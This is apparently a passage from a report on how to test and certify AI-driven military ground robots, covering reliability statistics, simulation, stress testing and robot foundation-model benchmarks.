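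The analogy with a human driving test fails mainly because an examiner can infer less from a robot's pass. A 40-minute test covers only a few streets in one town, but it is informative about a person because the examiner already knows a great deal about people, including that someone who brakes for a pedestrian in a red coat will brake for one in a blue coat. Nobody knows as much about neural networks, and Khlaaf and Myers West describe AI failures as "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human ones. Tate's proposal to test whether a system acts for the right reasons was an attempt to supply this knowledge.

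Copies of a robot also tend to make the same mistake. Suppose each of 100 soldiers independently has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a certain kind of scene. The chance that ten or more do so is less than one in a million. If 100 robots with the same error rate run the same model and respond identically, all 100 will misjudge 1 per cent of such scenes. The difference is smaller in practice, because soldiers share training and habits, and robots see different views. But Richard and colleagues warn that fleets built on one or two foundation models can fail together, and an enemy who discovers a painted sign that stops one robot can use it against the rest.

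However, robots that are copies of one another are in some ways easier to qualify than people, at least until they are retrained. Trials of one robot are evidence about every robot with the same weights and body, whereas a recruit's exam is evidence only about that recruit. Testers can also run a frozen model through thousands of simulated searches without it getting tired or getting better at guessing what the examiner wants to see.

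A later CNAS report by Wallin (2025) contrasts piloted systems, which benefit from human intuition, training and communication, with autonomous systems, which developers must program in advance to coordinate. This difference may be shrinking, because a robot that understands language can ask "Which squad?" when an order is unclear. Testers can measure how often it asks when it should and how often it asks unnecessarily. A difference in responsibility remains, because a soldier can refuse an unlawful order and can stand trial for obeying one, while the Pentagon's 2020 principles leave responsibility for an AI system with the department's personnel. Whoever approves or deploys the robot is responsible for a judgment that would have been partly a soldier's own.

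Comparing a robot with an average soldier can help a commander who may have to choose between sending a robot and sending a private, but the comparison can miss faults that matter for approval. Some people would require only that the robot do no worse than the soldier. Khlaaf and Myers West rightly reject human performance as a safety threshold, because safety concerns the harm a system causes while attempting its task, and machines cause harm in different ways. If soldiers injure bystanders on four supply runs in 10,000 and robots on two, the robots are safer on average. But if both people injured by robots were on crutches, because the model misreads crutches, officials would want to know that before approving the robot for a street with a hospital, and the average would not show it.

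### The cost of waiting

While testers work out pass marks, soldiers still have to carry the water themselves, sometimes under fire. Porter and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "we cannot wait for perfect solutions", because programmes were already fielding autonomous systems. Tate's 2021 paper quotes a similar warning from Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, and two co-authors that testing must not become a barrier to fielding AI in time for it to matter. The January 2026 strategy goes much further, requiring the department to deploy the latest frontier models within 30 days of public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. If a robot programme adopted the same deadline, testers would have 30 days to check whether a new model still recognised crutches.

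Fielding robots too quickly also carries military risks. If a platoon loses its water because its robots stopped at a painted sign, it is worse off than if it had never relied on them. John Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, called it risky to field AI as fast as possible to keep up with China, because some systems will not work as intended and "the adversary always gets a vote". He made the remark at the launch of Wallin's first report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

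The two costs can be compared in a simple way. Sending the robot is worthwhile if

b > p · h

where b is the harm it spares the soldiers on an average run, p is the chance that it fails seriously and h is the harm such a failure does. Urgency raises b, which can justify accepting a larger p, and for hauling water testers can estimate p. For an order that nobody has specified, they cannot, because nobody has said what a serious failure would be. A lieutenant whose squad is cut off may reasonably send the robot anyway, but no certificate should describe it as verified for that errand.

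## How many scenarios would have to be tested?

Once somebody has defined a serious failure for a task, the amount of testing depends on how rare that failure has to be. Suppose the hypothetical robot fails seriously on a proportion p of its supply runs, and that no run affects another. The chance that it completes n runs in a row without failing is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 10 per cent, it would complete 30 clean runs only about 4 per cent of the time, so a tester who sees 30 clean runs has good reason to think that p is lower. The usual standard is 95 per cent confidence, and the highest p that n clean runs leave open at that standard satisfies

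(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for n gives the number of clean runs that testers need, roughly 3/p. The last column below shows what each failure rate would mean for a fleet as busy as Ukraine's ground robots, which ran about 25,000 missions in August 2026.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time for one robot at 20 runs a day | Failures in 25,000 missions at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
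| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days | 250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 months | 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4 years | 2 or 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 41 years | Usually none |

These figures are minimums. A single failure raises the required number from 2,995 to about 4,740, and that number holds only if the developers leave the software unchanged. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that in nuclear protection systems, engineers correct the software after a failure and retest it from scratch. If a new model arrived every three months, one robot could not finish the five-month campaign before the next model arrived, but ten identical robots could finish in about two weeks.

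The formula requires that the test runs resemble real use, that each run be independent of the others, and that testers be able to detect every failure. Bishop and Povyakalo take these conditions from IEC 61508, an international safety standard. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, came close to meeting them. Testers put it through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Such a system normally returns to the same starting state after each shutdown, and testers know the correct response in advance because every simulated incident should shut down the reactor.

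Supply runs are less independent. Twenty runs on one afternoon share the same weather, crew and camera lens, so they provide less evidence than 20 runs on different days. A rule of thumb from survey statistics puts the effective number of runs at n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number per day, and r measures how alike runs on the same day are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 20 and r = 0.1, the 2,995 runs count as about 1,030, and could rule out only failure rates above roughly 3 in 1,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a theorem for checking how much confidence remains when independence is in doubt.

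If a generalist robot has 50 tasks, and testers can't use results on one to predict performance on the others, they need 50 × 2,995, or 149,750, runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on each. That would take one robot more than 20 years. Even a robot with a tenth of the allowed failure rate would probably fail about 15 times in that many runs, so testers would have to plan for extra runs.

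### When the mix of tasks changes

Officials might accept a weaker claim, that the robot fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its jobs overall. A test of 2,995 runs without a failure is enough to support that claim, however many tasks there are. The runs must follow the operational profile, which is how often each task and condition occurs in actual use. If the profile changes, the claim can be badly wrong.

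Suppose evacuating casualties made up 1 per cent of the test runs, or about 30 runs. Even if the robot succeeded in all of them, its failure rate on that task could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. This hardly affects the overall figure while evacuations remain rare. But if an offensive makes them half of the robot's work, the overall failure rate could approach 5 per cent without any change to the robot or its software. That is nearly 50 times the limit that the tests seemed to establish.

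Bishop and Povyakalo derived a general formula for this effect. If task i makes up a share sᵢ of real use and the robot has completed nᵢ clean runs of it, the overall failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is at most about

3 × (the largest value of sᵢ / nᵢ)

In the paper's example, 3,000 tests without a failure cover five kinds of demand and support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, but only six of those tests cover the rarest kind. If that kind grows from 0.2 to 10.2 per cent of use, the limit rises about 40-fold. With 300 more tests of the rare kind beforehand, the limit would have slightly more than doubled, and with 300 more of every kind, it would not have risen.

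The same formula gives a useful middle option for the 50 tasks. If officials can be sure that no task will ever exceed 10 per cent of the robot's work, 300 clean runs of each are enough to keep the overall limit at 1 in 1,000. That makes 15,000 runs, a tenth of the earlier total. But 300 clean runs leave open a failure rate of about 1 per cent on any single task, which may be acceptable for carrying supplies but not for carrying a casualty.

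Failure rates from ordinary testing also depend on the mix of conditions tested. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its accuracy is 94 per cent on a test set of mostly cats, 86 per cent on one of mostly dogs, and 90.7 per cent when cats and dogs appear in the proportions found in Germany. Testers can reweight old results to match a different mix if they recorded which conditions each test covered.

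Wiesbrock proposes that testers describe the operational envelope as a structured list of conditions, assign each a probability, and draw tests from the list. The worked example is automatic train operation, where timetables, track plans and weather records can supply many of the probabilities. A platoon has no such schedule for enemy attacks, but testers could log the orders the robot receives in service and add tests when the mix changes. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) develops this approach for software. However, the added tests come after the change, and an enemy can change the mix of orders overnight, for example by destroying a bridge.

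### Combinations of conditions

Each task also comes in many versions. If testers list 12 factors, such as load, surface and light, and give each four levels, there are 4¹² (16,777,216) combinations. One robot doing 20 runs a day would need about 2,300 years to try each combination once.

Combinatorial testing reduces this number by covering every combination of levels within small groups of factors, rather than every combination across all factors. The most common form, pairwise testing, includes each pair of levels from any two factors in at least one test, so the plan covers night with mud, night with smoke, and mud with a full load. Any two four-level factors have 16 pairs of levels, and each test can include only one of those pairs, so the plan needs at least 16 tests. Sixteen tests are enough for up to five such factors, while 12 factors need somewhat more.

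Good evidence supports the method in conventional software. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that 67 per cent of failures in one NASA application depended on only one value, 93 per cent on at most two and 98 per cent on at most three. No failure in any of the software studied needed a combination of more than six. Kuhn and colleagues nevertheless consider pairwise testing insufficient for critical software, because it may miss 10 to 40 per cent of bugs or more. Covering every combination of six levels among the robot's factors would take at least 4⁶, or 4,096, tests.

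Pairwise testing will reveal any pair of listed levels that always makes the robot fail, provided testers can recognise the failure. This guarantee suits a program with a line of code that runs only when pressure is low and volume is high. A neural network has no such lines, and nobody has shown that the limit of six holds for it. Its failures may depend on thousands of pixel values that no factor in the table describes, such as those that make up the shape of one reflection in a puddle.

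The guarantee also weakens if the robot behaves randomly. Suppose mud and a full load together make it slide off the track in one run out of five. A plan that includes this pair once will miss the problem 80 per cent of the time, and testers would need 14 runs of the pair to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Completing a pairwise plan without a failure also does not establish a low failure rate. Even if testers had drawn 16 combinations at random, 16 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 17 per cent.

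Gaps in pairwise coverage matter more in war, because an enemy who captures a robot can try combinations until it fails, then recreate the one that worked on the road. The enemy can also add a factor that nobody listed, such as a painted sign or a mirror. Pairwise testing can find ordinary faults early with few tests, but officials cannot treat full pairwise coverage as evidence of how a robot will perform against an intelligent opponent.

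### Failures too rare to test for

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, contains the best-known calculation of this kind, for driverless cars. It starts from the US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show the same for them.

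Waymo's driverless taxis have since covered a comparable distance, reaching 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The company reports that they have 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers. An independent study, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), counted 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

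This is strong evidence that driverless cars can be safer than people, but it doesn't refute the RAND argument, which was that nobody could drive that far before putting the cars on sale. Waymo collected most of the miles by carrying passengers, and the company calls the data retrospective and judges readiness by other means. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. An army could also collect evidence by using the robot, but it would have to field the robot before it had that evidence.

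The numbers are more extreme for software that controls aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait on average more than a million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running. Butler and Finelli also examined whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the wait. In one program, five fixes cut the failure rate per input from 98 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. But if the trend continued, reaching the aircraft standard would take 23 fixes in all, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

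Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another t hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of surviving the next thousand, but very little confidence about the next million. They also give figures from a command and control system, where testers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The common faults had shown up early, and the remaining ones took longer to find and improved reliability less when fixed.

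These papers don't rule out useful testing at ordinary levels of reliability. A platoon would gladly use a supply robot that fails once in 1,000 runs, and the first table shows that testers can establish that failure rate for a few well-defined tasks. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Rob Ashmore of Britain's defence science laboratory likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. But to show that the armed version aims at a bystander in fewer than one encounter in a million, testers would have to stage about three million encounters without a mistake.

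### Counting scenarios instead of miles

Developers of driverless cars have responded by testing scenarios. A scenario is a short, described situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, which testers can stage at different speeds and distances. Most miles are uneventful, so a hundred staged crossings may reveal more than thousands of miles of motorway. To turn the results into a safety argument, engineers estimate how often each scenario occurs and add up the risks:

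P(failure) = Σ fᵢpᵢ + u · pᵤ

Here fᵢ is the share of use in scenario i, pᵢ is the failure rate in that scenario, u is the share of use that matches no listed scenario, and pᵤ is the unknown failure rate in that share.

Scenario tests can expose a weak system quickly. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving competence and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The tests also uncovered previously unknown unsafe scenarios. Rejecting such a system is much easier than approving a good one, because testers soon see many failures when a car crashes this often.

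Approval depends on u. Suppose a dozen patterns again cover 95 per cent of the platoon's orders, and the robot never fails on any of them. With no evidence about the other 5 per cent, the overall failure rate could still be as high as 5 per cent, and further tests of the dozen patterns would not lower that limit.

Testers can at least estimate how much is missing from their list. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method that does this by counting the kinds of event seen exactly once. If a log of 2,000 orders contains 40 kinds that occurred only once, the chance that the next order will be of a new kind is about 40/2,000, or 2 per cent. The estimate holds only while soldiers keep giving orders in the same pattern, and it does not predict what the new orders will be or how dangerous a mistake in carrying them out would be.

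### Coverage of networks and agents

Testers of conventional programs often report code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. This works poorly for a neural network because almost any picture runs all of the code. Researchers have therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of the network's small calculating units, or neurons, that at least one test has activated. More elaborate versions examine how strongly neurons respond or how groups of them combine.

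A high score does not establish that the network is reliable. A few varied photographs might activate nearly every neuron in the robot's vision network without showing anyone on crutches. Wiesbrock accepts that these measures can reveal systematic errors, but objects that they ignore how often each input occurs in the system's intended setting, and so do not address whether the system is valid there. The same report makes this objection to combinatorial testing.

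A newer measure, for software agents built on language models, counts instructions instead of neurons. Many of these agents use "skills", which are written guides to a kind of work, such as editing spreadsheets. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) broke 202 of these guides into 4,283 checkable rules of the form "when this happens, the agent shall do that". They examined records of five agents attempting 87 tasks. A rule counts as covered if the situation it describes arose, whether or not the agent obeyed it.

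On average, the agents' runs covered only 38.66 to 45.51 per cent of the rules. Coverage was a poor guide to which agent succeeded more often. Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7 had the lowest coverage but succeeded on 52.87 per cent of the tasks, while the agent with the highest coverage succeeded on 40.23 per cent. Each agent's successful runs covered more rules than its failed ones, by about ten percentage points on average, perhaps because an agent that gives up early meets fewer situations.

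The broken rules proved more useful than the coverage score. When Tan and colleagues rewrote the guides to emphasise instructions that agents had ignored, the agents succeeded on an average of 16 per cent of the tasks they had failed before. Some of that improvement may be luck, since an agent can fail a task and succeed on the next try with the same guide.

The study's method would suit robots, although the study did not involve any. If the platoon's instructions include "when a room is locked, report it as unsearched", testers could count how many searches included a locked room. If none did, that rule would be untested, even if every search succeeded. Skill coverage shows testers where they have no evidence, but it cannot give a failure rate, and it misses any behaviour that the written instructions leave out.

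### Ways to manage with fewer live runs

The figure of 149,750 applies to a tester who relies only on live runs and doesn't use results from one task to predict results on another. Real testers can reduce this number, but each reduction depends on an assumption they have to justify.

**Simulation.** A computer can run a million supply runs overnight. What they reveal about the real robot depends on the following inequality, which compares each live run with a simulation of the same run:

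P(robot fails) ≤ P(simulated robot fails) + P(robot fails where the simulated one succeeds)

A million simulated runs can make the first term on the right very small, but only live runs can measure the second. To show without further assumptions that the second term is below 1 in 1,000, testers need 2,995 live runs in which the event it describes never happens. They need fewer if they have an independent reason to trust the simulator, such as well-understood physics. That reason is stronger for simulations of braking on a slope than for simulations of what a camera records in smoke.

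**Importance sampling** lets testers run dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then weight the results to correct for it. Suppose muddy bends at night with people on the track occur in 1 run out of 1,000, and the robot fails in 4 per cent of them and nowhere else. Its true failure rate is 4 in 100,000, so a tester using the ordinary mix of conditions would need 25,000 runs on average to see one failure. If half of 1,000 runs take place in the dangerous conditions, the tester will see about 20 failures. Weighting each failure by the conditions' real frequency divided by their frequency in the test (0.001/0.5 = 0.002) gives an estimated failure rate of 20 × 0.002/1,000, which is again 4 in 100,000.

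The method requires testers to know how common the dangerous conditions are, and the extra runs must include the conditions in which the robot fails. If the robot also fails in dense smoke and the test plan includes hardly any smoke, the estimated failure rate will be too low, and testers will not be able to tell this from the results.

**Adaptive stress testing.** When testers don't know where the robot fails, they can use adversarial testing, a computer-guided search that the Pentagon's AI guidebook covers. One form is adaptive stress testing, which researchers first applied to an aircraft collision avoidance system. A learning program controls the simulated surroundings and might make a pedestrian hesitate, add noise to a camera or shift a patch of mud. The program earns a reward when the robot fails and loses points for every unlikely event it uses, so it searches for the most probable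 sequence that ends in failure. Without this penalty, the search might find only very improbable failures, such as six people leaping in front of the robot at once.

An algorithm that searches for failures can find in hours what random trials would miss for years, and it imitates an enemy who looks for weaknesses. Its results depend on what it is allowed to change. If it can move pedestrians but not paint signs, it will never find a failure caused by a painted sign. A search that finds nothing also gives no failure rate, because the algorithm may have searched the wrong scenarios.

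**Prior evidence.** Testers rarely start from complete ignorance. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a cautious way of including earlier knowledge, called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε. The calculation then adopts the most pessimistic starting belief that fits this statement. After n clean runs, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a required limit b is at least

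θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Let ε be 1 in 10,000 and b be 1 in 1,000. An assessor who starts 90 per cent sure needs only 830 clean runs to become 95 per cent sure that the robot meets the limit. One who starts 50 per cent sure needs 3,270, more than the simple formula requires. Most of the saving therefore comes from the initial 90 per cent confidence, which somebody has to justify.

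A good record on earlier products is weaker evidence for a new one than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, an observer who knows nothing else should put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8 per cent. Even this estimate holds only if the next product resembles the earlier ones, and in 1993 they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products.

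Retraining raises the same problem every three months, because testers must decide how much the old model's clean runs count for the new one, and they may count for nothing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines two records of failure-free driving, and in one case the most pessimistic belief that fits the assumptions leaves no confidence in the limit for the second. The problem is easier for robots with narrow jobs. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, observe that vehicles with limited tasks in protected places, such as a heavy truck in an open mine, are under less pressure to change quickly, which helps their assessors.

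**Evidence shared between tasks.** The largest reduction in test runs comes from dropping the assumption that the 50 tasks have nothing in common. Carrying water and carrying ammunition, for example, both involve driving to a squad. Suppose each task uses three of eight skills, such as driving, finding a person and lifting a load, once each. Bishop and Povyakalo show that their formula also works for segments of a program that run in different combinations. Applied to the robot's skills, the formula requires about 3,000 failure-free uses of each skill to keep every task below 1 failure in 1,000. That is about 24,000 uses in total. Each run includes three, so about 8,000 runs could replace the 149,750.

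This works only if a skill is equally reliable in every task that uses it, and if every failure is a failure of some skill. This is plausible for a robot whose language model picks skills from a fixed set, because the same driving software runs whatever the load. Testers must still check that the model picks the right skill. A vision-language-action model has no separate driving software, so the word "ammunition" in an order could change how the robot drives. Testers can check for this by comparing how the robot drives the same stretch under different orders. If it passes people more closely when told to hurry, its routine water deliveries are poor evidence of how safely it would drive when taking blood urgently to a casualty.

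## How do robot foundation models perform outside the conditions they were tested in?

Testers can use evidence from one task to judge another only if a robot behaves much the same when the task or the surroundings change. Researchers have measured how far this holds for arms, humanoids and small wheeled vehicles. Most of these robots handle household objects indoors, so the results are a better guide to how much performance can shift than to how the invented robot would do on a farm track.

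### When the lighting, camera, objects or wording change

Many developers report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. The best models now complete well over 90 per cent of the runs. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) keeps the tasks but varies the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the layout of objects.

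According to *RoboSeed* (2026), the model ABot-M0 completed 1,935 of 2,000 ordinary LIBERO runs (96.75 per cent). Without further training, it completed 8,027 of 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants (80 per cent), so its failure rate rose about sixfold. The table compares its results with those of OpenVLA-OFT, which LIBERO-Plus tested in 2025.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT (2025), success | ABot-M0 (2026), success |
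|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 56% | 66% |
| Arm's starting pose | 32% | 61% |
| Wording of the order | 80% | 84% |
| Lighting | 89% | 95% |
| Background | 93% | 94% |
| All variants, including noise and layout | 70% | 80% |

Both models perform well under new lighting and backgrounds, but much worse with a moved camera or a different starting pose. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes this as the usual pattern. A branch that knocks the camera bracket out of line might therefore affect the invented robot more than dusk would. However, the simulated changes may not be equally severe, and a dimmer lamp over a table is a much milder test than a moonless night.

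Better training reduces some of these weaknesses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent success across all LIBERO-Plus variants and 96.2 per cent with changed starting poses, a condition in which OpenVLA-OFT scored 32 per cent. The paper states that its method alone does not fully handle changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects.

Performance can vary with the severity of a change in ways that are hard to predict. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 at three levels of severity. Success fell steadily as the camera moved further, from 63 to 46 to 29 per cent. Adding irrelevant objects to the scene seemed to help, with success rising from 72 to 81.5 per cent. Under camera shake, success was 66 per cent at the first level and 64 per cent at the second, but dropped to 31.5 per cent at the third. A tester who had stopped at the second level would have concluded that shaking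 was harmless. Such abrupt drops make it unsafe to predict performance in untested conditions from results in tested ones.

Wear and careless assembly can also change a robot. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) kept the tasks fixed and altered 11 properties of the equipment, such as the camera mounting, the strength of the motors' response and the gripper pads. It ran nine models for 500 episodes per condition. The loss of performance varied greatly between faults and between models, and training on altered images did not help with faults that leave the images unchanged. A worn track on a platoon's robot would be such a fault, so trials with a new vehicle may not show how it would perform after three months at the front.

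### Does the robot follow the order or repeat a movement?

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that the performance of models with over 90 per cent success on LIBERO nearly collapsed when researchers moved the objects or slightly changed the task. In one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, succeeded 38 per cent of the time, while two older models never did. The problem persisted in 2026, when *RageVLA* attributed it to models replaying learned trajectories, much as a person might reach for a light switch in the dark.

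RageVLA addresses this problem by giving the network the objects' positions as a separate input. When the researchers altered this input, the robot's behaviour changed even in familiar layouts, which is direct evidence that it used the input. Its performance also fell much more slowly than π0.5's as objects moved further from their usual places. If a robot has a readable input of this kind, military testers could alter it in the same way to learn something about why the robot succeeds.

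Success may also be weak evidence that a robot understood its order. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every LIBERO order with a generic one such as "do something". A version of the π0 model, with the paper's steering method added, still completed 62.5 per cent of the tasks. It completed 96.2 per cent in one group of tasks but only 5.4 per cent in the group where the same scene allows several goals. If the depot holds only water in every trial, a perfect delivery record is no evidence that the robot can tell an order for water from one for ammunition.

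Scores are much lower when tasks need common sense. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five general-purpose models on tasks that depend on skills such as recognising where and how to grasp an object. No model scored above 30 per cent on any task. Models with quite different designs failed in much the same ways, so an army that bought robots from two makers could not assume that one would succeed where the other failed.

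### Unfamiliar homes and different bodies

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, ran one of the clearest tests in new places. In September 2026 it published results for its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes where it had collected no data. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese account. Figure gave no credit for partial success, so a living room counted as tidy only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys. Any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure, and the company did not adjust the model between homes.

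The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 blind trials, or 56 per cent, the technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A model with the same hardware and task data, but without the earlier training on recordings of human behaviour, succeeded in 9 per cent, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). This general training cut the failure rate from 91 to 44 per cent, which bears on Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that such training only adds ways to fail. The figures don't show whether new kinds of failure appeared.

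Figure had trained its robots on all three chores elsewhere, so the trials tested new homes and objects but no new tasks. The 420 trials also provide less evidence than trials in 420 separate homes would, because they averaged 14 per home. Even so, the scoring rules are stricter than most, and a military test agency could adopt them almost unchanged.

Training data from many places seems important for success in new ones. Physical Intelligence trained a version of π0.5 without the data that stationary robots collected in many other homes. In a test outside the training conditions, this version followed 33 per cent of orders, compared with 94 per cent for the full model. If the maker of the hypothetical robot had trained it on farm tracks in only two regions, testers would have reason to expect it to perform worse in a third.

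Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, tested Physical Intelligence's newer model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. It followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than π0.5 and π0.6 did. It also coped better with odd wording, such as a request for an object one might use to eat soup, and with instructions that reversed its training, such as putting the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. The company designed the reversed instructions to catch a robot that repeats habits, which makes them more informative than further tests of familiar chores.

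The model could also fold a T-shirt with a pair of larger, heavier arms that had never been used to fold laundry. It matched the first attempts of expert operators controlling the same arms remotely. This is good evidence that a skill can transfer from one robot to another, even when the second robot has to move differently, but weaker evidence of reliability, because the operators were new to the task on that robot.

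π0.7 takes settings for speed, quality and the absence of mistakes along with its instruction, so the same weights can behave differently when the settings change. Testers would have to record these settings as part of the configuration. Ai and colleagues also trained the model on recordings of earlier models' test runs, although they left out every test of generalisation. A military test agency that gives its recordings to the maker should expect the next release to be trained on them, and should withhold some scenes.

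Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks. According to the Chinese trade report *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026), success rose from 0 to 93 per cent at closing a toolbox, from 29 to 75 per cent at taking down a hanging mug, and from 0 to 52 per cent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The same model can therefore be good at one chore and mediocre at another that looks no harder to a person.

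The same model, working with a second one that keeps track of the job, sorted car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the company did not disclose the number or length of the trials. The precision of the 96 per cent figure depends heavily on the number of trials. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80 per cent, while 960 successes in 1,000 would put it near 95 per cent or above.

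### Blind trials on real robots

People who run robot trials can influence the results without meaning to. An engineer who knows that the new model is running may place the cup a little more conveniently, or wait longer before declaring a failure. The Toyota Research Institute's TRI LBM Team (2025) guarded against this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* by using blind, randomised trials, in which the staff did not know which model was in control and the order of the runs was random.

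The team compared models trained on many tasks with models trained on one, both in simulation and on real robots. Training on many tasks made the robots more successful and more robust, and let them learn complex new tasks from a fraction of the data. Because of the blinding, this is better evidence for general training than a company's demonstration. But it is evidence about the benefit of training, and a robot that learns a new task faster still has to be tested on that task.

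More recent work on real robots supports the same conclusion. *WLA³* (2026) tested a model on six tasks with new object positions, lighting and backgrounds. The model averaged 81.9 per cent, 15.7 points higher than π0.5 under the same rules. Developers had trained both models further on demonstrations of those six tasks, so the test did not cover new tasks.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) spread its evaluations across seven academic institutions to cover more places. Evaluators chose their own tasks and scenes and compared two models at a time. They ran more than 600 paired episodes with seven models. Their ranking was more accurate than one from conventional tests at a central site. For an army, this suggests trials run by several bases with different terrain may reveal more than the same number of trials on one range.

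A ranking, however, cannot establish that a robot is good enough. A standard way to turn paired contests into scores uses the formula

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

where s_A and s_B are the two robots' scores. Only the difference between the scores affects the result. Adding ten to every robot's score would leave every prediction unchanged, so no particular score means "safe to field". The best of seven poor robots would still come first.

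Real-world trials also remain scarce. *X2Real* (2026) attributes this to the limited number of robots and test sites, and adds that differences in hardware and procedure make results hard to reproduce elsewhere. The shortage of trials is the main reason for the interest in simulated testing.

### Can a simulator replace live trials?

Besides conventional simulators, researchers now use learned world models, which are neural networks that predict what a robot's cameras would record after each movement. The robot's own model can act inside the predicted video instead of a real room, and another model usually judges from the video whether the task succeeded.

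Some of these simulators rank robot models very well. *RoboWorld* (2026) re-created RoboArena's tests for eight models in 100 hours on one high-end graphics chip. Its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real results, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared a simulator's predictions with 540 real evaluations, 90 for each of six models, and found a correlation of 0.983. That simulator was given the first image and the movements each model had made, so it had to predict only the outcome of those movements.

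A simulator's predictions can correlate highly with real results and still be far off. Suppose four robots really succeed 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time, and a simulator predicts 68, 78, 88 and 98. The correlation is 1, yet the best robot fails in one run out of ten, while the simulator predicts one in fifty. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) rightly says a simulator should preserve the robots' success rates and risk profile as well as their ranking, but the key measure it defines is also a correlation.

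Studies that report the size of the errors are more useful for certification:

- *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight versions of a robot model from 300 starting positions. It ranked them perfectly and was off by 2.8 points on average and 7 at most. Another world model, included for comparison, underrated the three best versions by 12 to 18 points.
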